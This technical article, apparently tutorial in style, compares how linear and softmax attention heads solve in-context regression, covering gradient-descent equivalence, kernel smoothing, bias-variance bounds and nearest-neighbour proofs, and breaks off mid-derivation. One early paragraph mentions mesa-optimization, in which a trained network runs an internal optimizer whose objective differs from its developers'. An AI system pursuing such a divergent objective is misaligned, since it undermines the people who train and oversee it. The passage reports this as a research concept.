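# How Softmax Attention Changes the Algorithms Transformers Learn for In-Context Regression

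## In-context regression with linear and softmax attention

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. It became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Mokhtari, 2024) gives a typical prompt, which contains an instruction to name the capital city, some countries paired with their capitals, and then "India" alone. The model completes it with "New Delhi".

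The network is nearly always a transformer, which is built around attention. In an attention layer, each position in the input collects a weighted sum of information from the other positions. Most deployed models set the weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Much of the mathematics of in-context learning uses the raw scores as weights instead, because the resulting formulas are far easier to analyse. Theorists call this version linear attention. Their best-known result about it is that a trained layer performs gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, but it is not obvious how much of that result holds for softmax attention.

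### The task

Language tasks make it hard to identify the algorithm a network runs, because nobody can write down a function like the one that maps countries to capitals. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) popularized a cleaner setting, in-context regression. A prompt holds $n$ labelled examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and one unlabelled query $q$. Each input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and each label is $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where $f$ is an unknown function and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The network has to output a number close to $f(q)$.

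Every prompt comes with a new $f$. In the basic version $f$ is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and the experimenter draws a fresh weight vector $w$ from a Gaussian distribution for each prompt; Garg and colleagues used $d=20$ and no noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y(q)-f(q))^2\big]$$

over many such prompts, where $\hat y(q)$ is the network's prediction. After training the weights are frozen. Since the next prompt contains a function that the network has never met, any ability to fit it must lie in the fixed computation that leads from prompt to prediction. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, describe the procedure as learning a learning algorithm from data.

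The loss determines the best answer but not the algorithm for computing it. The best answer is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which averages $f(q)$ over all the functions that could have produced the prompt, weighted by their probability. On noiseless linear tasks with Gaussian weights, this is ordinary least squares, which recovers $w$ exactly once the prompt holds $d$ independent examples. With noise, it becomes ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on large weights. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) sorts theories of in-context learning into two families, one in which transformers imitate gradient descent and one in which they perform Bayesian inference. The two need not conflict on this task, because the Bayesian account concerns which answer is best and the gradient-descent account concerns how the network computes an answer. A single attention layer cannot compute least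 squares in general, so training can at most find the best predictor that the layer's formula allows. Softmax changes that formula, so it can change the algorithm the layer learns.

Which algorithm a transformer learns also matters for AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained network itself runs an optimizer, whose objective may differ from the one its developers trained for. Gradient descent inside a transformer is the main evidence offered that training can produce such an optimizer, and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) calls its trained networks mesa-optimizers.

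### Linear attention as one gradient step

A transformer takes a regression problem as a sequence of tokens, each a vector of $d+1$ numbers that stacks an input and its label. The query's token has a zero in place of the label. An attention head multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get its key, query and value vectors. It scores example $i$ by the dot product of its key with the query token's query vector, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values.

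The theoretical papers strip this down further. They let keys and queries depend only on the inputs, and values only on the labels, so the score of example $i$ becomes $x_i^\top M q$ for one learned $d\times d$ matrix $M$. If $M$ is a multiple of the identity, the score is just a multiple of the dot product $x_i\cdot q$, and the prediction of linear attention is

$$\hat y_{\text{lin}}(q)=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i\cdot q)\,y_i ,$$

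where the number $\eta$ absorbs all the learned scales.

Now forget the transformer and fit a linear model $w\cdot x$ to the same examples by gradient descent. The squared-error loss and its gradient are

$$R(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla R(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

At $w=0$, the gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ from there gives $w_1=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction at the query is then $w_1\cdot q=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot q)$, which matches the linear-attention formula exactly for every prompt and query. If $M$ is a general matrix, the same calculation gives preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix multiplies the gradient before the step, lengthening it in some directions and shortening it in others.

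Each further step of gradient descent takes another layer. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer updates the examples' tokens along with the query's. After the first layer, the label slot of example $i$ holds the model's remaining error on that example, $y_i-w_1\cdot x_i$, instead of $y_i$. A second layer of the same form therefore sums the inputs weighted by these errors, which gives the downhill direction at $w_1$. The query's label slot starts at zero and accumulates the prediction with its sign reversed, so a final multiplication by $-1$ recovers the prediction.

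A single gradient step from zero barely counts as optimization. The vector $w_1$ is a constant times the average of the products $y_i x_i$, and one can compute it without defining a loss function. Garg and colleagues used this average as a baseline, alongside nearest neighbours and least squares, and did not describe it as gradient descent. For one layer, "gradient descent" and "correlate the labels with the inputs" describe the same arithmetic. The optimizer interpretation is more convincing for deeper models, where each layer has to operate on the errors left by the previous one.

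### Where the gradient-descent account came from

Two groups proposed this account in parallel, in work that first appeared in 2022. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the construction above and compared it with a single trained linear-attention layer. They trained the layer on noiseless prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step whose size they had tuned for the same task distribution.

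*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) studied complete transformer layers, including the softmax and feed-forward parts. It proved that a fixed number of these layers can take a gradient step if each token's vector has room for a multiple of $d$ numbers. With room for a multiple of $d^2$, the layers can instead update a ridge-regression solution to include one more example. In the experiments, the textbook method that best matched a trained transformer changed with the network's depth and the amount of noise, so even the early evidence that softmax transformers learn gradient descent was mixed.

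Both constructions leave a gap: suitable weights can exist without training ever finding them. Von Oswald and colleagues made this point about the construction of Akyürek and colleagues, and could answer it for their own only with experiments. The proofs came in 2023. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, considered one linear-attention layer, Gaussian inputs and noiseless linear labels, and showed that one step of preconditioned gradient descent attains the global minimum of the training loss. If the inputs have the same variance in every direction, the preconditioner reduces to a plain step size,

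$$\eta^*=\frac{n}{n+d+1}.$$

The reason for this value is visible in the error itself. For inputs and weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, the expected squared error of one step of size $\eta$ works out to

$$d\left[\left(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\right)\eta^2-2\eta+1\right],$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $\eta^*$. The term $(d+1)/n$ comes from the accident of which inputs the prompt happens to contain. Short prompts make the gradient unreliable, and the best response is a smaller step.

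With step size $\eta^*$, the layer still leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the label variance unexplained. For $d=20$ and a prompt of 40 examples, the step size is about 0.66 and the unexplained share is about 34%, while least squares would have no error on the same prompt. By the theorem, a single linear-attention layer can do no better than one gradient step, which is not an especially good regression method.

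Two more papers followed within weeks. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training by gradient descent converges to the same optimum, which does not follow from characterizing the minimum alone. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, characterized the minimum for a different data distribution. Ahn and colleagues have a weaker result for several layers, showing that multi-step preconditioned gradient descent is a critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero. For more than two layers, they leave open whether any better point exists. All of these proofs assume attention without a softmax.

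### Softmax attention as a weighted average

With the softmax restored, the same head predicts

$$\hat y_{\text{soft}}(q)=\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,y_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{\omega\,x_i\cdot q}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\omega\,x_j\cdot q}} .$$

Here $\omega$ is the key-query scale, which multiplies the scores, and $\mu$ is the value scale, which multiplies the weighted average. The standard formula, as Ott gives it, also divides the scores by the square root of the key dimension, but that constant can be included in $\omega$. In linear attention only the product of the two scales affects the prediction, so $\eta$ was enough. In softmax attention the two scales have separate effects because $\omega$ is inside the exponential.

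What $\omega$ does is easiest to see when all inputs have length one. Then $|x-q|^2=|x|^2+|q|^2-2\,x\cdot q=2-2\,x\cdot q$, so $x\cdot q=1-\tfrac12|x-q|^2$ and

$$e^{\omega\,x\cdot q}=e^{\omega}\,e^{-\omega|x-q|^2/2}.$$

The factor $e^{\omega}$ is the same for every example and cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. What remains is a bell curve in the distance between example and query, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\omega}$. (The appendix of the paper behind Mokhtari's talk, Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, drops the one half in the exponent. The slip changes the meaning of $\omega$ by a factor of two and nothing else.)

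Statisticians have known this predictor since 1964 as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, or kernel smoother. It predicts a weighted average of the labels, with more weight on nearer inputs. Its one tuning parameter, the bandwidth, is the distance over which the weights fall off, here about $1/\sqrt{\omega}$. At $\omega=100$ the bandwidth is about 0.1, or roughly six degrees of arc on the unit sphere. Collins and colleagues call the neighbourhood of the query whose examples have appreciable weight the attention window, which narrows as $\omega$ grows.

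Von Oswald and colleagues also noticed the connection. They used "kernel smoothing" for a single attention layer with or without the softmax, and considered it a limited view that comes from looking at only one layer. They use the term more loosely than statisticians do. A linear-attention layer's weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so its output is not an average of the labels in the ordinary sense.

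The identity also requires the inputs to have equal length. Otherwise an extra factor $e^{\omega|x_i|^2/2}$ remains after the division and gives longer inputs more weight, regardless of where the query is. The linear-attention papers use Gaussian inputs, which vary in length. With $d=20$ and $\omega=1$, an example whose squared length is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 24 times the weight of an average-length example at the same distance from the query. Collins and colleagues avoid the problem by placing their inputs on a sphere, or on a stretched sphere for which the matrix $M$ can compensate.

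How wide should the window be? Take $\mu=1$ and subtract the true value from the prediction:

$$\hat y_{\text{soft}}(q)-f(q)=\sum_{i}a_i\,\big(f(x_i)-f(q)\big)+\sum_i a_i\,\varepsilon_i .$$

The first sum is the bias, which arises because the examples in the window are not at the query and so have somewhat different true values. The second sum is the noise left after averaging, and its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2$. For a given set of inputs, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus this variance. The variance is $\sigma^2/n$ when the weights are equal and $\sigma^2$ when one example has all the weight. Narrowing the window thus tends to reduce the bias and raise the variance.

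How quickly the bias grows with the window depends on how fast $f$ changes. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $f$ is the smallest number for which $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,|x-x'|$ for all inputs $x$ and $x'$, so a smooth function has a small $L$. The bias is at most $L\sum_i a_i|x_i-q|$, which is $L$ times the attention-weighted average distance from $q$ to the examples.

Collins and colleagues describe two extremes. If every task is a constant function, the best window is infinite ($\omega=0$), because distant examples are as informative as near ones and averaging all of them removes the most noise. If the label is instead constant within small cells around the example inputs and changes abruptly between cells, only the nearest example is useful, and the best $\omega$ grows without limit.

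A statistician would normally choose the bandwidth after looking at the data, but training fixes a head's $\omega$ once, based on the whole distribution of tasks. Collins and colleagues prove that the best value of $\omega$ rises with $L$ and falls with $\sigma^2$. They also point out that linear attention has nothing comparable to adjust, because rescaling its scores multiplies every weight by the same factor.

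### A worked example

Three examples on the unit circle show all of this numerically. They are at 0, 60 and 180 degrees, and the true function is the first coordinate, so the labels are 1, 0.5 and −1. The query is at 10 degrees, where the true value is 0.98. The table gives the weight on each example, the prediction, the squared bias, and the factor that multiplies $\sigma^2$ in the variance.

| Predictor | 0° | 60° | 180° | Prediction | Squared bias | Variance factor |
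|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\omega=0$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Softmax, $\omega=1$ | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Softmax, $\omega=10$ | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Linear, $\eta=1$ | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.33 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Without noise, the narrow window at $\omega=10$ is almost perfect, but it relies on a single label, so its prediction includes nearly all of that label's noise. When $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.22, the wider window at $\omega=1$ has lower expected error despite its bias.

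In the linear row, the example on the far side of the circle has the same weight as the nearest one, but with a minus sign. This is right for a linear function, which satisfies $f(-x)=-f(x)$, so a label of −1 at 180 degrees is as informative as a label of 1 at 0 degrees. The softmax head at $\omega=10$ discards that information. Linear attention with $\eta=1$ has smaller bias and variance here than softmax at $\omega=1$, and a step size of 1.29 would make its prediction at this query exact. Changing the step size rescales the linear weights but keeps them in the ratio 1 : 0.65 : −1.

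If the function is instead the absolute value of the first coordinate, the Lipschitz constant is still 1 and the true value at the query is still 0.98, but the label at 180 degrees becomes 1. In linear attention the near and far examples now cancel, and the prediction at $\eta=1$ drops to 0.11. The softmax head predicts 0.81 at $\omega=1$ and 0.98 at $\omega=10$. Linear attention relies on opposite inputs having opposite labels, while softmax attention relies on nearby inputs having similar labels.

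The softmax assumption reduces accuracy on linear tasks even when there is no noise. With $\mu=1$ the prediction is a weighted average with positive weights, so it can never leave the range of the labels in the prompt. If we delete the example at 0 degrees from the earlier linear function's prompt, the remaining labels are 0.5 and −1, and no choice of $\omega$ gets the prediction above 0.5, though the true value is still 0.98. Linear attention reaches 0.98 from the same two examples with a step size of about 1.5. Setting $\mu=2$ would raise the softmax head's upper limit to 1, but it would also double every prediction that was already correct. This restriction applies to a single head. A layer adds up the outputs of several heads, and if one of them has a negative value scale, the combined weight on a distant example can be negative.

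## What the best single softmax head computes

When a single softmax head has a value scale of one, the only important number left to choose is the key-query scale $\omega$, and its best value depends on the tasks. Collins and colleagues worked out this dependence for two families of regression tasks and proved several consequences. Their theorems are about the weights that minimize the training loss, regardless of how those weights are found.

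### The restricted head and its tasks

The theorems use the simplified head introduced earlier, whose values come only from the labels. If a task $f$ and its negative $-f$ are equally likely, an optimal head doesn't use the inputs in its values, so leaving them out doesn't hurt performance. But the proof doesn't determine the value scale $\mu$. Collins and colleagues set it to one for simplicity, although the choice matters.

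Both task families have a random direction $w$, drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and a random intercept $b$. An affine task is a tilted plane,

$$f(x)=s\,(w\cdot x)+b .$$

A ReLU task, named after the rectified linear unit $\max(z,0)$ common in neural networks, is a plane folded along a crease, with a separate slope on each side:

$$f(x)=s_1\max(w\cdot x,0)+s_2\max(-w\cdot x,0)+b .$$

The slopes and the intercept are independent and uniform between $-L$ and $L$. No task is steeper than $L$, and most are much flatter, since the mean squared slope is $L^2/3$. A head trained on these tasks therefore adapts to a typical steepness proportional to $L$.

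For inputs on the unit sphere, the best $M$ is a multiple of the identity, and for inputs on a stretched sphere it undoes the stretch, so only $\omega$ remains to be chosen. Rotating the query before comparing it with the examples would not reduce the expected squared error. This error is the average of $f(q)^2$ plus the average of the squared prediction, minus twice the average of the product of $f(q)$ and the prediction. Removing a rotation leaves the two squared terms unchanged, because the tasks and inputs are distributed the same way in every direction. It raises the average product, because labels at nearby points are more strongly correlated than labels at distant ones.

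### How the best scale depends on L, σ and n

The direction of two of the dependences follows from an argument simpler than anything in the paper. Every task with Lipschitz constant $L$ is $L$ times a task with Lipschitz constant 1, and the intercept drops out of the error because the attention weights sum to one. The expected squared error is therefore

$$L^2B(\omega)+\sigma^2V(\omega),$$

where $B$ is the error from using labels at the wrong places, for $L=1$, and $V$ is the average of $\sum_i a_i^2$. Collins and colleagues prove that $V$ rises with $\omega$. Write $\lambda=\sigma^2/L^2$, and let $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ be the best scales at $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own $\lambda$, and adding those two inequalities gives $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,(V(\omega_1)-V(\omega_2))\le 0$. Hence the best $\omega$ never falls when $L$ rises and never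 rises when $\sigma$ does, for any prompt length and any dimension. It also depends on $L$ and $\sigma$ only through their ratio, and if there is no noise at all it does not depend on $L$.

The theorem adds the rate. Its central quantity is

$$\Lambda=\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2},$$

which is large when the prompt is long, the functions are steep or the labels are clean. For ReLU tasks, with $\beta=1/(d+2)$, the best scale lies between orders $\Lambda^{\beta}$ and $\Lambda^{2\beta}$. For affine tasks, with $\alpha=1/(d+4)$, it lies between orders $\Lambda^{\alpha}$ and $\Lambda^{2\alpha/(1-\beta)}$. "Order" here means up to constants that depend on $d$ alone and that nobody has computed.

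These exponents come from balancing bias against variance. A head with scale $\omega$ averages over a window of radius about $1/\sqrt\omega$. In the proof, the number of examples inside it shrinks like $n\,\omega^{-d/2}$, so the noise that survives the averaging is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\omega^{d/2}}{n}.$$

All the exponents of $\Lambda$ get small in high dimensions because of the power $d/2$. When $d is large, narrowing the window slightly leaves almost no examples in it, so even a large change in steepness changes the best $\omega$ only a little.

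The bias depends on the shape of the task functions. A Lipschitz function changes by at most $L/\sqrt\omega$ across the window, so its squared bias is at most of order $L^2/\omega$. Affine functions have less bias because an overestimate on one side of the query cancels an underestimate on the other. Some bias remains because the query's neighbours lie on a sphere. Their average is slightly inside the sphere, which pulls the prediction toward the intercept.

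For affine tasks with unlimited examples, the pull can be computed exactly. At $d=5$, the weighted average of the inputs points in the direction of the query, with length 0.49 when $\omega=3$ and 0.79 when $\omega=9$. The head with $\omega=9$ therefore predicts $b+0.79\,s\,(w\cdot q)$, which has the correct intercept but a slope that is 21% too small. For large $\omega$, the fractional shortfall in slope is close to $(d-1)/(2\omega)$, so the squared bias is of order $L^2/\omega^2$.

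The theorem's trade-off, in which a head can reduce its bias only by concentrating its attention closer to the query, results from both fixing the value scale at $\mu=1$ and giving the tasks a random intercept. If the tasks had no intercept, a head with $\omega=9$ and $\mu=1/0.79$ would recover the slope exactly in the limit of long prompts, without needing a narrow window. With a random intercept, the same $\mu$ would inflate $b$ by 26%.

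ReLU tasks fall between the two cases. They behave like affine functions except near the crease, where the cancellation fails. The proof bounds their squared bias from below by order $L^2/\omega^2$ and from above by order $L^2/\omega$. Balancing the upper bound against the noise gives $\omega$ of order $\Lambda^{2\beta}$ and a loss of order $L^2\Lambda^{-2\beta}$, so the best head's loss is at most of that order. Its $\omega$ must therefore lie between order $\Lambda^{\beta}$ and order $\Lambda^{2\beta}$, since the squared bias would exceed that loss if $\omega$ were far smaller, and the noise would if it were far larger. The exponents differ by a factor of two because the lower and upper bounds on the squared bias differ.

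### Worked numbers

Take $d=5$, $n=20$, $L=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, so that $\Lambda=2000$. Doubling $L$ quadruples $\Lambda$ to 8000.

| Bound on the best $\omega$ | Power of $\Lambda$ | Order at $L=1$ | Order at $L=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, lower | 1/7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| ReLU, upper | 2/7 | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| Affine, lower | 1/9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Affine, upper | 7/27 | 7.2 | 10.3 |

Doubling the steepness of the ReLU tasks multiplies the two orders by about 1.2 and 1.5. In 20 dimensions the factors would be about 1.07 and 1.13.

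These are comparisons of scale, not predictions of what a trained head would have. The hidden constants could change every entry by a large factor. The ranges at $L=1$ and $L=2$ overlap, so the theorem alone does not show that the best $\omega$ rises when $L$ doubles. Even with all constants set to one, $L$ would have to grow by a factor of about $\sqrt\Lambda$, or 45, for the ReLU lower bound at the new $L$ to exceed the upper bound at the old one. For smaller changes in $L$, the rescaling argument above shows which way the best $\omega$ moves.

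The proof also does not cover prompts of this size. For ReLU tasks, it requires $n$ to exceed $(L\log n/\sigma)^d$. With these values of $d$, $L$ and $\sigma$ and a constant of one, that means more than a trillion examples. The theorem describes a limit, so the evidence for prompts of 20 or 200 examples has to come from experiments.

Some of the exponents could also be sharper. For affine tasks, the appendix's two-sided estimate of the loss is smallest at $\omega$ of order $\Lambda^{2/(d+4)}$, where the loss is of order $L^2\Lambda^{-4/(d+4)}$. The next step in the appendix uses only the weaker power $\Lambda^{-2/(d+4)}$, which leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds. With the stronger power, the bounds match, and the minimizing $\omega$ for affine tasks is of order exactly $\Lambda^{2/(d+4)}$, or about 5.4 in the example.

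Another error affects both families. The count of examples in the window treats the surface of the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions as $d$-dimensional, but it has $d-1$ dimensions. Correcting this replaces $d$ with $d-1$ in the exponents and changes the ReLU orders from 3.0 and 8.8 to 3.5 and 12.6, but the qualitative conclusions stay the same.

A proof sketch in the published version by Collins and colleagues can mislead on the same point. It correctly gives a squared bias of order $L^2/\omega^2$ for linear functions, but then balances $L^2/\omega$ against the noise.

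### Measured scales

The main experiments train $M$ with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, on one fresh task per step. They use $d=5$ and, by default, $L=1$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $n=20$. The measured outcome is the spectral norm of $M$, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This norm equals $\omega$ when $M$ is $\omega$ times the identity. Each curve averages ten runs of 2,000 steps.

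Besides ReLU tasks, Collins and colleagues trained on cosine tasks, $f(x)=\cos(L\,w\cdot x)$, which the theory does not cover. The proof about the form of $M$ requires the correlation between labels to keep falling as points move apart. Cosine tasks don't meet this requirement because a cosine takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

In both families, the norm grew more slowly with more noise ($\sigma$ from 0 to 10) and faster with longer prompts ($n$ from 5 to 500). It was also larger for larger $L$ (from 0 to 3.2), both for inputs spread evenly over the sphere and for inputs concentrated in some directions. All of these trends are in the predicted direction.

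The result for $L$ on ReLU tasks is still hard to attribute to the optimum. Without noise, the best $\omega$ is the same for every positive $L$, and at $\sigma=0.01$ the noise can add at most 0.0001 to the loss, so the optima for $L=0.8$ and $L=3.2$ should nearly coincide. Collins and colleagues call the growth with $L$ surprising because a larger $L$ need not mean larger gradients of the training loss. For ReLU tasks it does, because at a given $M$ the noiseless part of the gradient is proportional to $L^2$. The curves may therefore partly reflect how fast the heads were training, but Adam divides out much of the overall size of a gradient, so this explanation is uncertain too. The cosine runs are better evidence that the optimum depends on $L$, because changing $L$ in a cosine changes the number of its bends, and the best window therefore shrinks as $L$ grows even when the labels are noiseless.

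### A window chosen before the prompt arrives

Because training fixes $\omega$, the head cannot adapt its window to a particular prompt. If a prompt's examples come from a nearly flat function, the head still averages over the narrow window that suited its training tasks.

By the transfer theorem, a head trained on ReLU tasks with Lipschitz constant $L$ has loss at most of order $L^2/\Lambda^\beta$ on any new task function with the same Lipschitz constant. This direction is not difficult to prove, because the upper bounds on bias and noise do not depend on the function's shape.

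Collins and colleagues also claim the converse, that a matching Lipschitz constant is necessary. Their theorem covers ReLU tasks of different steepness. If the new constant $L'$ is larger than $L$, the window is too wide and the loss grows like $L'^2$, compared with $L'^{2d/(d+2)}$ for a head trained for the new tasks. If $L'$ is smaller, the window is too narrow, and the remaining noise keeps the loss above a fixed level however flat the new functions are.

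"Necessary" is a strong word for this, because a moderate mismatch degrades the prediction gradually. At $d=5$, the two growth rates imply a penalty of order $10^{4/7}$, or about 3.7, for a tenfold increase in steepness. The floor for flat functions is more serious. On constant tasks, the ideal head averages all $n$ labels and has error $\sigma^2/n$, while the error of the head from the worked example is larger by a factor of order $\Lambda^{5/14}$, or 15.

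The experiments with $d=5$, $n=200$ and $\sigma=0.01$ support the sufficiency claim well. Heads trained on affine, ReLU and cosine tasks, all with $L=1$, had similar test errors on each of the three families. For example, a head trained only on affine tasks predicted cosines about as well as one trained on cosines. This is expected because a head with a single adjustable window can't store the shape of a function.

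The claim that training and test tasks must have similar smoothness rests on one comparison. On cosine tasks with $L=1$, a head trained on affine functions with $L=1$ did well, while heads trained on cosines with $L=0.1$ and $L=10$ did badly, so matching the smoothness mattered more than matching the function family. But by the usual definition of the Lipschitz constant, the mismatch for $L=0.1$ is closer to a hundredfold than tenfold. When $t$ stays between $-1$ and 1, the slope of $\cos(0.1\,t)$ is at most $0.1\sin(0.1)$, about 0.01, while the maximum for $\cos t$ is 0.84. The functions with $L=0.1$ vary by less than the noise, so for a head trained on them, averaging all the labels in its context is a sensible solution. The experiment shows that large mismatches ruin the prediction, but it doesn't test smaller ones, such as a factor of two.

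A mismatch in prompt length has a similar effect. The best $\omega$ grows with $n$, but a trained head's $\omega$ is fixed, so the head cannot narrow its window for a longer prompt. More examples then remove the noise but not the bias. In the five-dimensional case above, a head with $\omega=9$ would still predict 79% of the slope with a million examples in the prompt.

### Ignoring irrelevant directions

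Inputs often contain features that are unrelated to the label. These features harm a kernel smoother because two inputs can agree on everything relevant and still be far apart. If the label depends on only $k$ of the $d$ directions and the head ignores the rest, the problem becomes $k$-dimensional, which is much easier. On the unit circle, 16% of evenly spread inputs lie within distance 0.5 of a query, compared with about 0.02% on the unit sphere in ten dimensions. A prompt with 50 examples would therefore have about eight inputs within that distance on the circle and almost certainly none on the sphere.

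The low-rank theorem shows that the optimal head makes this reduction when the tasks are linear and all depend on the same $k$ directions. Let the columns of the matrix $B$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. Then the best $M$ is $c\,BB^\top$ for some positive number $c$. Multiplying by $BB^\top$ removes the irrelevant part of each input before the head compares it with another, so distance in the irrelevant directions does not affect the weights, even when the irrelevant part is far larger than the relevant part.

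But the theorem holds only under severe restrictions. It covers noiseless labels with any number of examples, or noisy labels with exactly two examples. The relevant and irrelevant parts of every input must each have a fixed length and a uniformly distributed direction. $M$ must be symmetric, and its size on the relevant directions can be at most $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the length of the relevant part of the input.

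That cap excludes narrow windows. It keeps the optimal head's scores between $-1$ and 1, so the largest attention weight is at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times the smallest. Such a head averages over most of the prompt with a mild preference for near examples. The values of $\omega$ between 3 and 9 in the worked example would violate the cap. The theorem about the scale and the theorem about the directions therefore apply to different regimes, and neither proves that a head with a narrow window learns to ignore irrelevant directions.

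Experiments suggest that the softmax head learns to ignore irrelevant directions more widely. With $d=10$, $k=2$, $n=50$ and $\sigma=0.01$, Collins and colleagues trained softmax and linear attention on three low-rank families: linear functions plus a constant 2, squares of linear functions, and cosines. They measured the ratio of $M$'s response to the irrelevant directions to its weakest response to a relevant one. Over five trials, this ratio and the test error on 500 new tasks fell together during training for the softmax head in all three families. Linear attention learned no meaningful structure.

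### The lower bound for linear attention

A further theorem supports the paper's claim that softmax is necessary. For ReLU tasks and inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, the loss of linear attention is at least of order $L^2$ for any $M$ and any number of examples in the prompt. The softmax head's loss goes to zero as the prompt grows. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to the window, which linear attention cannot adjust.

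The proof points to another cause. Its final bound is $L^2/3$, which is exactly the variance of the random intercept $b$, and it applies to affine tasks as well. Linear attention multiplies each label by $x_i^\top Mq$. Reversing the sign of the query reverses the sign of the whole prediction, so for a given prompt the predictor is an odd function of $q$. Split the task into an odd part and an even part, $f=f_{\text{odd}}+f_{\text{even}}$, where the intercept belongs to the even part. Averaging the squared error over $q$ and $-q$ gives

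$$\big(\hat y_{\text{lin}}(q)-f_{\text{odd}}(q)\big)^2+f_{\text{even}}(q)^2 .$$

Neither the prompt nor $M$ can reduce the last term. Reflecting each function about its own mean instead, as the appendix does, leads to the same obstacle.

For ReLU tasks, the even part has a mean square of $L^2\left(\frac13+\frac1{6d}\right)$, slightly more than the paper's bound. At $d=5$ this is $0.37L^2$. A predictor that ignores the prompt and always outputs zero has a loss of $0.40L^2$, so linear attention can do only slightly better.

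If every input has an extra coordinate that always equals one, linear attention can add a multiple of the average label to its prediction, which is enough to fit an intercept. At $d=5$, this reduces its unavoidable error on ReLU tasks from $0.37L^2$ to about $0.01L^2$, and the remaining error is due to the crease. On affine tasks the unavoidable error disappears, and with suitable weights the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. By the estimates above, the loss of the softmax head with $\mu=1$ shrinks more slowly on affine tasks, roughly like $n^{-4/9}$ at $d=5$, so the amended linear attention would have lower loss on long enough prompts.

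The theorem therefore shows that linear attention without a constant input cannot fit constants, but it provides little information about the value of an adjustable window. After the amendment, softmax still has an advantage, but a much smaller one, on functions with an even part that varies with the input, such as the absolute value. Even the original comparison separates the two only when $\Lambda^\beta$ is large. In the worked example, the softmax guarantee $L^2/\Lambda^\beta$ is of order $0.34L^2$, about the same as the lower bound for linear attention.

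The same symmetry affects the experiment on irrelevant directions. Squares and cosines are even functions, so if $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely inputs, the best linear-attention matrix for these tasks is zero. Linear attention had structure to learn only in the family with the constant 2, where the constant is several times larger than the function's typical variation and acts as noise in the slope estimate.

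Collins and colleagues describe kernel smoothing as a simpler mechanism that can explain what a softmax head does in their setting, but they do not present their result as a refutation of the gradient-descent account. They acknowledge that regression prompts are a stand-in for language models, which learn from next-word prediction and still pick up tasks from examples. Their model has one layer with one head. More layers are hard to analyse this way because each layer changes the vectors that the next one compares.

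## Proofs that training reaches a nearest-neighbour rule

The theorems of Collins and colleagues describe the weights with the lowest loss, but they don't show that training finds them. Gradient descent starts from initial weights, follows the slope of the loss downhill, and stops wherever the slope is zero, even if much better weights exist.

A softmax head can get stuck like this on a simple problem. Suppose $\omega$ and $\mu$ both start at zero, the tasks are linear functions without an intercept, and the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere. Changing $\omega$ alone has no effect, because the output is multiplied by $\mu$, which is zero. Changing $\mu$ alone adds a multiple of the plain average of the labels, which is uncorrelated with the value at the query. The loss therefore has zero slope in both parameters, so training never changes them.

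A proof about training therefore has to follow the weights from a particular starting point. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett did this for linear attention. For a single softmax head, the clearest results are for tasks where the best attention window shrinks to a point and the head only has to copy a label.

### Copying the nearest label

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, studied a head that learns to copy the label of the closest example. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels have mean square one and are uncorrelated with each other given the inputs, as independent coin flips between 1 and −1 would be. The correct answer at the query is the label of the nearest example, so the true function is constant in the cell around each example and changes abruptly between cells. Collins and colleagues found that the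 best $\omega$ grows without limit in this case.

The squared error shows why. Let $a_*$ be the attention weight on the nearest example. For given inputs, and ignoring the query's own token for now, the expected squared error is

$$(1-a_*)^2+\sum_{i\neq *}a_i^2 .$$

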